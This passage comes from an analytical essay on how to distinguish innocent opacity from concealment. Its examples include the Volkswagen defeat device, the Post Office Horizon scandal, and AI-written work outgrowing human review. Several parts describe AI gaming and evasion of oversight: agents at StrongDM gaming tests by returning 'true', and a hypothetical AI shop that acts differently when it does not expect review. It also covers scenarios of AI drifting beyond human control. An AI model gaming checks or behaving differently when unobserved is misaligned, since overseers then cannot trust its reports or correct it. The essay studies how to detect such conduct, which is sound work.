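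An inspection shows little if the organization chooses the inspector or limits what the inspector may examine, as Enron did with its first inquiry. The offer of inspection also has to address any innocent reasons for refusing. A hospital might refuse because the records belong to its patients, for example, so the inspector would need to accept records without names. Inspection can overcome secrecy, but it doesn't help when nobody can interpret the formula.

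An AI-run shop has no commercial reason to keep its spending secret from its owner, so trade secrecy does not justify refusing to answer the owner's questions about it. If the shop does not answer, the record may be missing, or an instruction about someone else's privacy may prevent disclosure. The owner can check both explanations, and if neither accounts for the silence, the owner has a strong reason to investigate.

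### How much AI developers disclose

The principal needs a baseline for how much organizations normally withhold, as well as one for unreadable reports. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led research group, provides a rough baseline for companies that develop large AI models. It scores each company out of 100 on what it has disclosed about how it builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

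In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

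The average score is 40, so leaving a question unanswered is normal, and we can infer little about a developer from an omission. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, which makes it harder for others to claim that they can't. But they may have more to lose by answering. A developer being sued over copyright, for instance, risks more by listing its training data than one that licensed everything. That risk is a reason to keep the list from the public, and perhaps from a court as well.

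The index measures public disclosure, so a company with a low score could still be entirely open with its regulator. Similarly, redactions in an AI company's published incident report matter much less if an independent investigator has seen the full text. A principal would learn more from how often developers refuse confidential requests for information, which the index does not record.

### Withholding and complexity in European law

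A court may have to decide a case without ever learning why a product is opaque. The European Union's revised rules on liability for defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), provide for this. They count software as a product and cover products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026.

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 eases this burden if the company withholds evidence or if the product is too complex for the claimant to prove the case.

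| | The company withholds evidence | The product is too complex |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 requires | The claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity |
| What the claimant must show first | Enough facts to make the claim plausible | That a defect, or a causal link, is likely |
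| What the court presumes | The defect | The defect, the causal link or both |

Courts have no choice about applying either presumption once its conditions are met, but the company can rebut it with evidence.

The difference in what the claimant must show fits the theory. A company that withholds evidence from a court gives it some reason to suspect a defect, so the claimant needs to add only a plausible case. Technical complexity gives no such reason, because it is common in sound products too, so the claimant must supply separate evidence that a defect or causal link is likely. The presumption then puts the burden of explaining the product on the company, which is usually better placed to do so. Neither rule requires the court to find that the company meant to hide anything.

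Article 9 also makes it much harder for a company to use trade secrets as an excuse for withholding evidence, because courts can order measures to keep those secrets confidential during and after the case. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the company's interest in its secrets. A company can therefore still successfully argue that a request goes too far, and it should not face the presumption for withholding evidence the court never required. Courts can also require evidence in an easily understandable form, which should discourage companies from overwhelming a claimant with documents.

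A company can also avoid liability under Article 11 if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the company cannot rely on its own engineers' failure to understand the product. It is not yet clear how courts will apply this defence to AI systems whose workings no one can fully explain.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. They may not make its protections stricter or looser. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has adopted it, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

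The directive would probably not help a European defendant in Loomis's position. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but does not list time spent in prison.

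## Volkswagen and the Post Office: concealment in software and about software

A court can order a company to hand over code that it guards as a trade secret, but reading the code exposes concealment only if the concealment is in the code. Volkswagen built a deception into the software that controlled its diesel engines, and researchers later found it. Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, had ordinary bugs. People who knew about the bugs later hid them from the courts and from the branch managers whom Horizon's figures incriminated.

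### A gap between the laboratory and the road

Regulators approve a car after measuring its exhaust in a laboratory. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn, while a driver follows a fixed speed profile. The US city test takes 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km. Regulators publish the procedure so that anyone can repeat it, so manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

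The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed on real roads. It expected US diesels to be fairly clean because US limits were strict, and it was not looking for fraud. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how engineers from West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. They drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

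*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on a dynamometer belonging to California's regulator.

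This gap did not prove cheating, because hills, cold air and hard acceleration can make any car pollute more on the road than in a laboratory. ICCT (2017) put average NOx emissions from diesel cars in major markets at 2.3 times the limit. After the scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit, by an average factor of more than six, according to an article from the University of Michigan. If 90% of all models exceed the limit, a model that cheats is at most about 1.1 times as likely to exceed it as a model picked at random.

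The size of the gap did not set Volkswagen apart either. The US limit was about a quarter of the European limit in force until 2014, so 15 to 35 times the US limit is roughly 0.7 to 1.5 grams per kilometre. Six times that European limit is about 1.1 grams. The European figures are a poor baseline for honest engineering, though, because many manufacturers there had also programmed their emission controls to weaken in ordinary driving. They claimed legal exemptions, for instance to protect the engine.

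### Volkswagen's explanations

Volkswagen at first blamed ordinary causes too. For about a year, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, the company cited various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled about half a million cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulator tested updated cars and found only limited improvement.

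The regulator's engineers then changed the test by driving a car through one part of the standard cycle repeatedly on the dynamometer. Its NOx emissions rose over the session, even though the exhaust system was warm enough to clean the gas properly. Hills and weather could not explain the rise, because the car was in a laboratory. The EPA and California made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device, a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

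To get US approval, a manufacturer had to list every device that adjusts the emission controls, say what it senses and justify it (ICCT, 2016). The list was confidential, so a manufacturer with a genuine engine-protection feature would have had little reason to leave it off. Volkswagen's omission of its mechanism was therefore much stronger evidence of deliberate concealment than Northpointe's refusal to publish its formula.

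### What the engine software did

In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues published the most detailed account of the device, *How They Did It*. They got much of the software from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, and technical documents from car enthusiasts who trade them online. They could not be certain that the documents were genuine, but the key parts matched the code.

1. When the engine started, the software switched to a test setting if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hPa. Almost any start below about 2,000 metres would qualify.
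2. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. Pairs of curves marked the distances a car would have covered at each moment of known emissions tests.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software cancelled the test setting. A 2009 version had seven pairs. Later versions had ten, and for three of them, holding the steering wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second also counted as straying. Nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer.
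4. With the test setting off, the engine could use different values for fuel injection and for exhaust recirculation, which feeds exhaust gas back into the engine.

A driver who covered the 17.8 km of the US city test in ten minutes on a highway would soon leave that test's curves. Recirculating less exhaust then benefited the company because it produces more NOx but less soot, which wears out the particle filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when Volkswagen had to guarantee 120,000.

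The documents call the test setting the "acoustic condition", which suggests it was first meant to make the engine quieter. Noise control can explain a switch that depends on temperature or engine speed. But no property of an engine depends on whether the car has followed the timetable of a government test, so the curves are very hard to explain innocently.

The device also treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out, so a mistake would add some wear to the filter but would not make the car fail a test. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. The engine switched to a dirtier fuel mixture when the driver turned on the air conditioning, which laboratories left off during tests. General Motors said this addressed a stalling problem, and it paid an $11 million fine.

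Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's curves. They found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software versions spanning eight years. They concluded that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, had written the code, and that Volkswagen had enabled it by choosing the settings. An engineer at either company could have known only part of the scheme.

In the Fiat 500X, the researchers found by hand a simpler device that the search program would have missed. Once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds, about the length of a standard test, the car cleaned its NOx trap less often. Bosch's documents labelled one set of controls "homologation" (official approval) and the other "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. A timer does not strictly detect a test, but it has almost the same effect as a device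 that does.

### When a change in conduct is evidence

A difference between test and road emissions is strong evidence of concealment when investigators keep the physical conditions the same and change only the signs that the car is being tested. If a car on a dynamometer emits more NOx when someone turns the steering wheel, the increase can't be needed to protect the engine, because the engine is doing the same work as before. A car can have an innocent reason to detect the dynamometer, since its stability system might otherwise react to two wheels spinning while the others stand still, but using that information to change the emissions is suspicious. The ICCT has since published a seven-step method for finding such changes by testing vehicles, without access to the code.

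Replaying an AI-run shop's work with and without an announced review is the same kind of test. An honest shop might check its arithmetic more carefully before a review, as people do, but extra care would not explain why a shop bought forbidden stock only when it expected no review.

Volkswagen's response to questions is further evidence. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that employees had refined the software to recognize tests more precisely and had told regulators that the updates were improvements. It also admitted that in August 2015, shortly before it confessed to regulators, about 40 employees destroyed thousands of documents, some of them because they took a company lawyer's remarks as a suggestion to do so. As with Arthur Andersen's shredding of Enron documents, the destruction doesn't show what the files contained, but Volkswagen's guilty plea and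 the code removed most of the doubt.

The road study that started the Volkswagen case was cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the university received about $69,387 for it, and that they first heard of the project in November 2012, almost three years before Volkswagen confessed. But the study could only show the gap, and it took a regulator with its own laboratory and the power to keep cars off the market to explain it. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, says serendipity played a major role.

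### Horizon's bugs

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, used it for every Post Office transaction. At the end of each trading period, usually four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the postmaster liable. A postmaster could see the size of a shortfall but often had no way to tell whether theft, a typing error or the software had caused it.

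Horizon was complicated for good reasons. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, explains that branches sold services for hundreds of other organizations, including banks, energy companies and the vehicle licensing agency, and that many of these needed their own software. The system began as a joint project with the government department that paid welfare benefits. After the department withdrew, the Post Office kept adding products to what was left.

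Bugs are normal in such a system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses or gains. Unlike the effects of Volkswagen's device, these errors went in both directions, so nobody seems to have designed them. The Post Office made their effect one-sided by treating the false losses as debts or as evidence of crime.

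The receipts and payments mismatch, the first bug listed in Fraser's (2019) *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, is especially useful for following what people knew. It appeared in 2010 with a new version, Horizon Online. If a postmaster with a discrepancy began to close the trading period, cancelled, and then moved on to a new balancing period in the same session, the discrepancy vanished from the branch's figures but remained in the Post Office's central accounts. The postmaster saw no warning and would think the branch had balanced. Programmers had apparently not allowed for that sequence of steps, a common kind of mistake.

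The bug affected about 60 branches. Staff of Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss it in 2010, and notes of the meeting came out in later litigation. Those present worried that if the bug became widely known, it could cause a "loss of confidence in the Horizon System" and affect court cases in which postmasters disputed Horizon's data. One option was for Fujitsu to change the figures in a branch's accounts directly. According to the notes, this could raise questions about tampering, and moral questions if the Post Office did not tell the branch.

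There could be honest reasons not to announce a bug before fixing it, such as preventing false claims, but they do not apply to court cases. In England and Wales the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it had a legal duty to give defendants material that might help them. In October 2010 a jury convicted a postmaster, Seema Misra, of theft. A Fujitsu engineer who had written an analysis of the bug a few weeks earlier gave evidence for the prosecution, but the jury did not hear about the bug. It could not have caused Misra's shortfall, which arose under the older version of Horizon. But she was arguing that Horizon could be wrong, and the bug was a documented example of Fujitsu's software losing track of a discrepancy.

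In August 2010 a Post Office manager wrote an internal defence of Horizon that considered whether to commission an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions. Like a developer that avoids testing a doubtful risk score, the Post Office could keep saying it had no evidence of a general fault as long as it did not look for one.

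### Altering accounts from a distance

Postmasters suspected that someone outside the branch could change their accounts. If that was possible, the court case against a postmaster was much weaker. In 2015 the Post Office told the BBC programme Panorama that nobody could edit branch transactions remotely and that Horizon had no function for doing so.

The 2010 notes show that people at both companies had discussed exactly such a change. In 2014 the consultants Deloitte told the Post Office that Fujitsu staff could add transactions to branch accounts. The Post Office's 2015 denial therefore contradicted its own files, though this does not prove that whoever wrote it lied, since they may not have seen either document.

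In 2016 a group of postmasters, eventually about 555 of them, sued the Post Office. Their lawyers asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a database of Horizon's faults. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed and later called it a red herring. During the 2019 trial it also applied to have the judge removed, which failed but disrupted the trial for weeks. A defendant is entitled to contest a case hard, so the application is weak evidence of concealment. The Post Office's treatment of the log is stronger evidence, because the log was an obvious place to look for bugs and the experts relied on it heavily once they had it.

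The court found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete branch data without the postmaster's knowledge, and that the original Horizon system was not remotely robust. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, emphasize the judge's criticism of the Post Office's evidence. They represented the postmasters, but the judge was blunter than they were and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

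### The 2013 advice

The mismatch bug came up again in July 2013 in a report by Second Sight, forensic accountants whom the Post Office had hired to examine the postmasters' complaints. The Fujitsu engineer had told the accountants about it. This alarmed Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, because the engineer had not mentioned such bugs in his evidence to the courts. On 15 July Clarke advised the Post Office that the engineer had broken his duty as an expert witness and that it should not use him again. He also wrote that the Post Office had failed in its own duty to defendants.

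The Post Office acted on part of this advice. It had lawyers review past cases and send some convicted postmasters new material, and its prosecutions based on Horizon data stopped that autumn. But the postmasters did not learn of the advice itself until November 2020, during their appeals. English law normally keeps a lawyer's advice confidential, which is a respectable reason to withhold the document but does not justify withholding its substance. The Post Office could have kept Clarke's text confidential and still told the postmasters that a prosecution witness had left out bugs he knew about.

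The Post Office had also started weekly calls to collect reports of Horizon problems. In a second piece of advice, in August 2013, Clarke relayed what others had told him, writing that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes of an earlier call. He had also heard that some people did not want minutes at all, because they thought the Post Office would not have to disclose what nobody had written down. He warned that destroying the records could be a crime. The inquiry has not yet published a finding on whether anyone shredded the minutes.

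If Clarke's information was right, this is better evidence of concealment than any bug. A confused organization has no particular reason to destroy its notes just after learning that a court may want them. Some honest organizations routinely delete records, so an investigator should check whether the deletions follow an existing schedule or started when people began asking questions. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and called the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" because of the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure.

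### Structural secrecy

Much of the Horizon story could have happened without anyone deciding to hide anything. The best account of how this can happen is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

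Many people concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan worked through a large archive of NASA documents and disagreed. She argued that the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had come to accept the damage as normal, one flight at a time. The other part of her explanation was what she called structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides work and passes on information can keep people from knowing things even if nobody is hiding them. Specialists see only their own part of a problem. Reports get shorter at each level of management, so doubts get left out. Managers were supposed to report unresolved problems to their superiors, but those who took part in the argument thought they had settled it.

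Horizon had all the conditions for this. Fujitsu ran the system and kept the error log, while the Post Office dealt with postmasters and prosecuted them. Paula Vennells, the former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had "no sense there was any conspiracy at all", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. In its apology, the Post Office (2025) spoke of many people making choices over two decades, which fits Vaughan's account reasonably well but does not settle what any of them knew.

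Structural secrecy predicts that the people who have the knowledge are not the people responsible for passing it on, that a direct question to the right person gets an answer, and that the records survive. NASA's records survived, which is why Vaughan could write her book. The table applies these predictions to Horizon.

| What happened | Does structural secrecy explain it? |
|---|---|
| Helpline staff told postmasters that nobody else had the problem | Largely, if each operator saw only a few calls |
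| Senior executives believed reports that Horizon was sound | Possibly, if the people below them left out the bugs |
| The 2010 notes list the effect on court cases as a risk of the bug becoming known | No, because the people present knew about both the bug and the cases |
| The Post Office denied remote access in 2015 | Only if nobody who knew better saw the statement |
| Convicted postmasters did not learn of the 2013 advice for seven years | Hardly, because the advice itself explained what the Post Office owed them |
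| Someone reportedly ordered staff to shred minutes | No |

Vaughan's account therefore works best for the early years and for people far from the software. It fails when someone knew both about a fault and who was entitled to hear of it. Both explanations can also be true at once, because a few people who withhold information can leave everyone above them honestly ignorant. Alan Bates, who led the postmasters' campaign, made a similar claim about the government. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* reports that he told the inquiry that civil servants and the Post Office were "briefing ministers in the direction they wanted".

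It is hard to say when innocent opacity became concealment. The test from the case of a useful muddle is whether the organization would have cleared up the confusion if the hidden information had been welcome. By 2010 the answer seems to be yes, because the meeting notes list damage to confidence and to court cases as reasons for caution. If the analysis had shown that Horizon's figures were right, the Post Office would surely have wanted juries to hear it. The change may have come earlier, since the Fujitsu employees who found faults before the launch also chose whom to tell.

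### What the inquiry has found so far

The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to postmasters and with compensation, but its introduction includes some findings about what employees knew. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concludes that a number of Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original Horizon could produce false data, and that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". This wording leaves room for structural secrecy, because someone who should have known may have been careless or badly informed. For Horizon Online, the version with the mismatch bug, the inquiry makes the stronger finding that a number of employees of both companies knew.

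Williams has left the evidence for these findings to later volumes. In Williams (2026), *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, he wrote that the five remaining volumes would appear together and that he was still some months from finishing. He has to warn everyone he intends to criticize and consider their replies, which may change his conclusions.

The criminal investigation is slower still. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police have interviewed 12 of the suspects under caution. Prosecutors have not yet decided on charges, and the police say they need 210 investigators to finish the case files by late 2027 or early 2028.

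The Post Office investigations and litigation have cost far more than the study that exposed Volkswagen's emissions. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that the inquiry heard 298 witnesses and examined close to 2.3 million pages. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police hold eight million documents and project a budget of up to £19.3 million for 2026/27. The postmasters settled their case in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of bringing it.

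Volkswagen's deception was easier to establish partly because anyone could repeat the measurement on another car. The Horizon investigators cannot repeat a 2010 meeting, so they depend on what people wrote down and kept. An owner of AI-run shops can avoid some of this difficulty by having every error log and internal message copied automatically, before any dispute arises, to an archive that the shops cannot edit. If a shop's own copy later differs from the archived one, the owner can see what changed and whether it changed before or after someone first asked about it.

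## AI-run work that grows faster than people can read it

An archive that the shops cannot edit protects the owner against missing records, but AI staff can fill it much faster than people can read it. Most of it may then go unread even though nobody has hidden anything. Before treating an unread record as suspicious, the owner needs to know how much honest AI-run work goes unread. The best figures come from software companies, because programmers' tools log every change and review.

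### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company gave the researchers its records of AI use and the history of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

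Because there were also more developers, total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table combines this growth with the shares of pull requests that people reviewed, assuming the starting shares describe early 2025.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
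| A reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person other than the author reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no second person looked at grew ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84% by the end.

This makes a missing human review weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it might once have been. Suppose that everyone who slips something improper into the code avoids human review. When honest colleagues skipped review 11% of the time, dishonest people were about nine times as likely as honest ones to skip it, which is a likelihood ratio of about nine. At 32%, the ratio is about three, even though dishonest people behave as they did before.

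The thinner review caused no obvious harm at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did quick follow-up fixes. But these measures miss slow-growing defects, and He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also regard the company as unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools, so less work probably goes unread at other firms.

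Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

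Some of the remaining human review also depends on AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or to guide their reviews.

### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once while he supervised. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, and the resulting change added 1,009,272 lines. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

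Reading speeds for code vary widely, so the table gives three assumed speeds for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

| Assumed reading speed | Original code | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lines an hour (close checking) | 2.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 300 lines an hour | 11 months | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 lines an hour (skimming) | 3 months | 6 months |

Sumner would have had to read about three lines a second, eight hours a day, to get through the additions in the 11 days. Instead he read parts of the old and new code side by side and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong. He also had an existing set of tests with more than a million individual checks, which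 worked whatever language Bun was written in.

One mistake that got through shows how opacity of scale works. The translation limited how many long file names Bun could store, using a temporary number that a comment beside it marked as a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some users' projects exceeded. Anyone who read that line would have known about the problem, but it was one of about a million lines.

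Sumner lists 19 such regressions, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that the new version repairs. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had a reason to present the project well. Willison (2026), an outside programmer, at least confirmed that the new code was in use by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program.

Translation is also an easy case, because the old program defines what the new one should do. A team building something new has no such reference and must find another way to check code it has not read.

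### How much of the work AI really runs

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company, that went further and banned people from writing or reviewing code. The team found that AI agents cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". It therefore wrote descriptions of what a user would try to do, and often kept them outside the code to hide them from the agents writing it. Agents then act out these scenarios against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, and a language model estimates what fraction of the attempts would satisfy the user.

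AI does the programming at StrongDM but does not run the company, since people still decide what to build and they design the system that checks it. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, calls the engineers' new job "semi-monitoring". He had seen the system working and was impressed, but he doubted the economics because the team recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI.

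Andon Market is less autonomous than its publicity suggests. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna made nearly all the decisions about stock, design and hiring. But the founders of Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits, their company employs and pays the staff, and they step in when needed. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm.

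In all these cases, people still set the goals and hold legal responsibility, but AI has taken over the detailed work and much of the knowledge of how it gets done.

### Clear logs, unclear decisions

Even an owner with unlimited time to read might not learn why an AI-run unit did something. When several agents share the work, each may keep an accurate log without any one log containing the whole decision. Suppose three agents run a shop that keeps buying candles it cannot sell at full price.

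| Agent | Entry in its log | What nobody told it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Candle sales rose 40%, so I expect higher demand | The price had just been cut |
| Purchasing | The forecast is higher, so I doubled the order | The storeroom was already full |
| Pricing | We have too many candles, so I cut the price | The forecast treats discounted sales as new demand |

Every entry is true and every step is reasonable. The shop overbuys because the three steps form a loop, which no agent planned and no log records. An owner who asks each agent for its reasons will get three honest answers and still not learn why the shop overbuys. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, except that agents can pass on work thousands of times a day.

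*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem in real systems. Agents that plan, execute and evaluate work can together obscure important information before any person sees a result. The details are scattered across components that may change or disappear, so even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

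How well the owner can piece together an explanation also depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organization governs all the agents, several share a platform with agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. If the candle supplier's agents also adjust their prices to the shop's orders, part of the explanation is in logs that the shop's owner has no right to see. Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents may drift into forms that people cannot read, which would make even a complete set of logs less useful.

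Within one organization, the owner can reduce the problem by requiring agents to state their reasons in each message and cite the message that prompted it. The forecasting agent would then have received the sales figure with the note "after a 30% discount". An investigator could also follow the citations back from the order to the price cut without reading everything else. This assumes that no agent has falsified its records.

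### Organizing agents so that others can check them

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system meant to make AI work easier to trust by copying the separation of duties in human institutions. One agent, the Composer, drafts the text. A second, the Corroborator, has all the sources and checks whether they support the claims. A third, the Critic, cannot open the sources and judges only whether the argument is complete and makes sense. The software enforces these limits, so the Critic could not open the sources even if another agent persuaded it to try. A draft has to satisfy both checkers.

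The system completed 69% of 474 tasks, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed task. Successful documents took about 4.3 rounds of revision, and their quality scores rose by 79% on average between the first submission and the last. The Corroborator judged that 52% of the documents it checked contained fabricated material. In one task that the Composer could not do honestly, it at first invented content, but after five rounds of criticism it declined and proposed alternatives without being instructed to.

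The results are encouraging but don't show that the separation caused the improvement. Waites ran no controlled comparison, so repeated revision alone might have improved the results as much. All the agents used models from one family, so they may share blind spots, and the 52% figure is only as reliable as the Corroborator. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

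Separating agents also has a drawback. It withholds information from each of them, which is what made the candle decision so hard to follow. Waites's design reduces this problem by giving one checker the full sources. An owner who copies it should make sure that at least one checker can see the whole chain of messages and does none of the work it checks.

### How understanding could slip away

Some researchers think that many firms could drift beyond human understanding in this way, even if no AI system deceives anyone. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Each company replaces managers with AI because its competitors are doing so. The companies grow so fast and become so complicated that even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating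 them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces people, these institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people become less able to correct them.

Competition gives organizations a strong reason to skip reading AI-written code. In Bun's case, reading all the added code at 300 lines an hour and an assumed wage of $100 an hour would have cost about $336,000, while the AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices. A rival that skipped the reading would have saved two-thirds of the combined cost and finished more than a year sooner.

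People who stop reading the work may also lose the ability to resume. Mitchell and colleagues link this to the "irony of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators lose the skills they need to take over if the machine fails. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding and debugging code. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

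This evidence supports the first steps of the scenarios, in which output grows faster than people can review it and skills weaken, but it does not show that whole firms will escape control. Customers, insurers and courts can demand explanations, which gives firms a reason to spend money on understanding the work. The company that He and colleagues studied could also have hired more reviewers or slowed down.

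### Whether outrunning the readers is a choice

That possibility raises an objection to calling any of this opacity innocent. Nobody forces an organization to produce more than it can read, so by Kroll's reasoning its managers have chosen their ignorance. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's system makes it hard by design to trace who is responsible for a fault. Scale also does not always excuse leaving code unread. One program that StrongDM's team released has about 32,200 lines, which a person could read in less than three weeks at 300 lines an hour.

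Like Kroll's argument, this establishes who is responsible but not whether the motive was speed or secrecy. StrongDM announced its rule publicly, which a company trying to hide unread code would be unlikely to do. An owner can often distinguish the two motives by offering a unit extra time and money to write a readable account of some piece of its work. A unit that was merely too busy should accept, and one that refuses can no longer blame a lack of time or money. Sumner's long account of the Bun project, including its failures, is the kind an owner would hope to see, though organizations that volunteer such accounts are probably more open than most.

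The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI developers are a stricter version of this test. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and call in the people responsible at short notice, so that those people have no time to cram. They spend up to about ninety minutes explaining, without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, since no one in the industry can. If the team fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until someone understands it.

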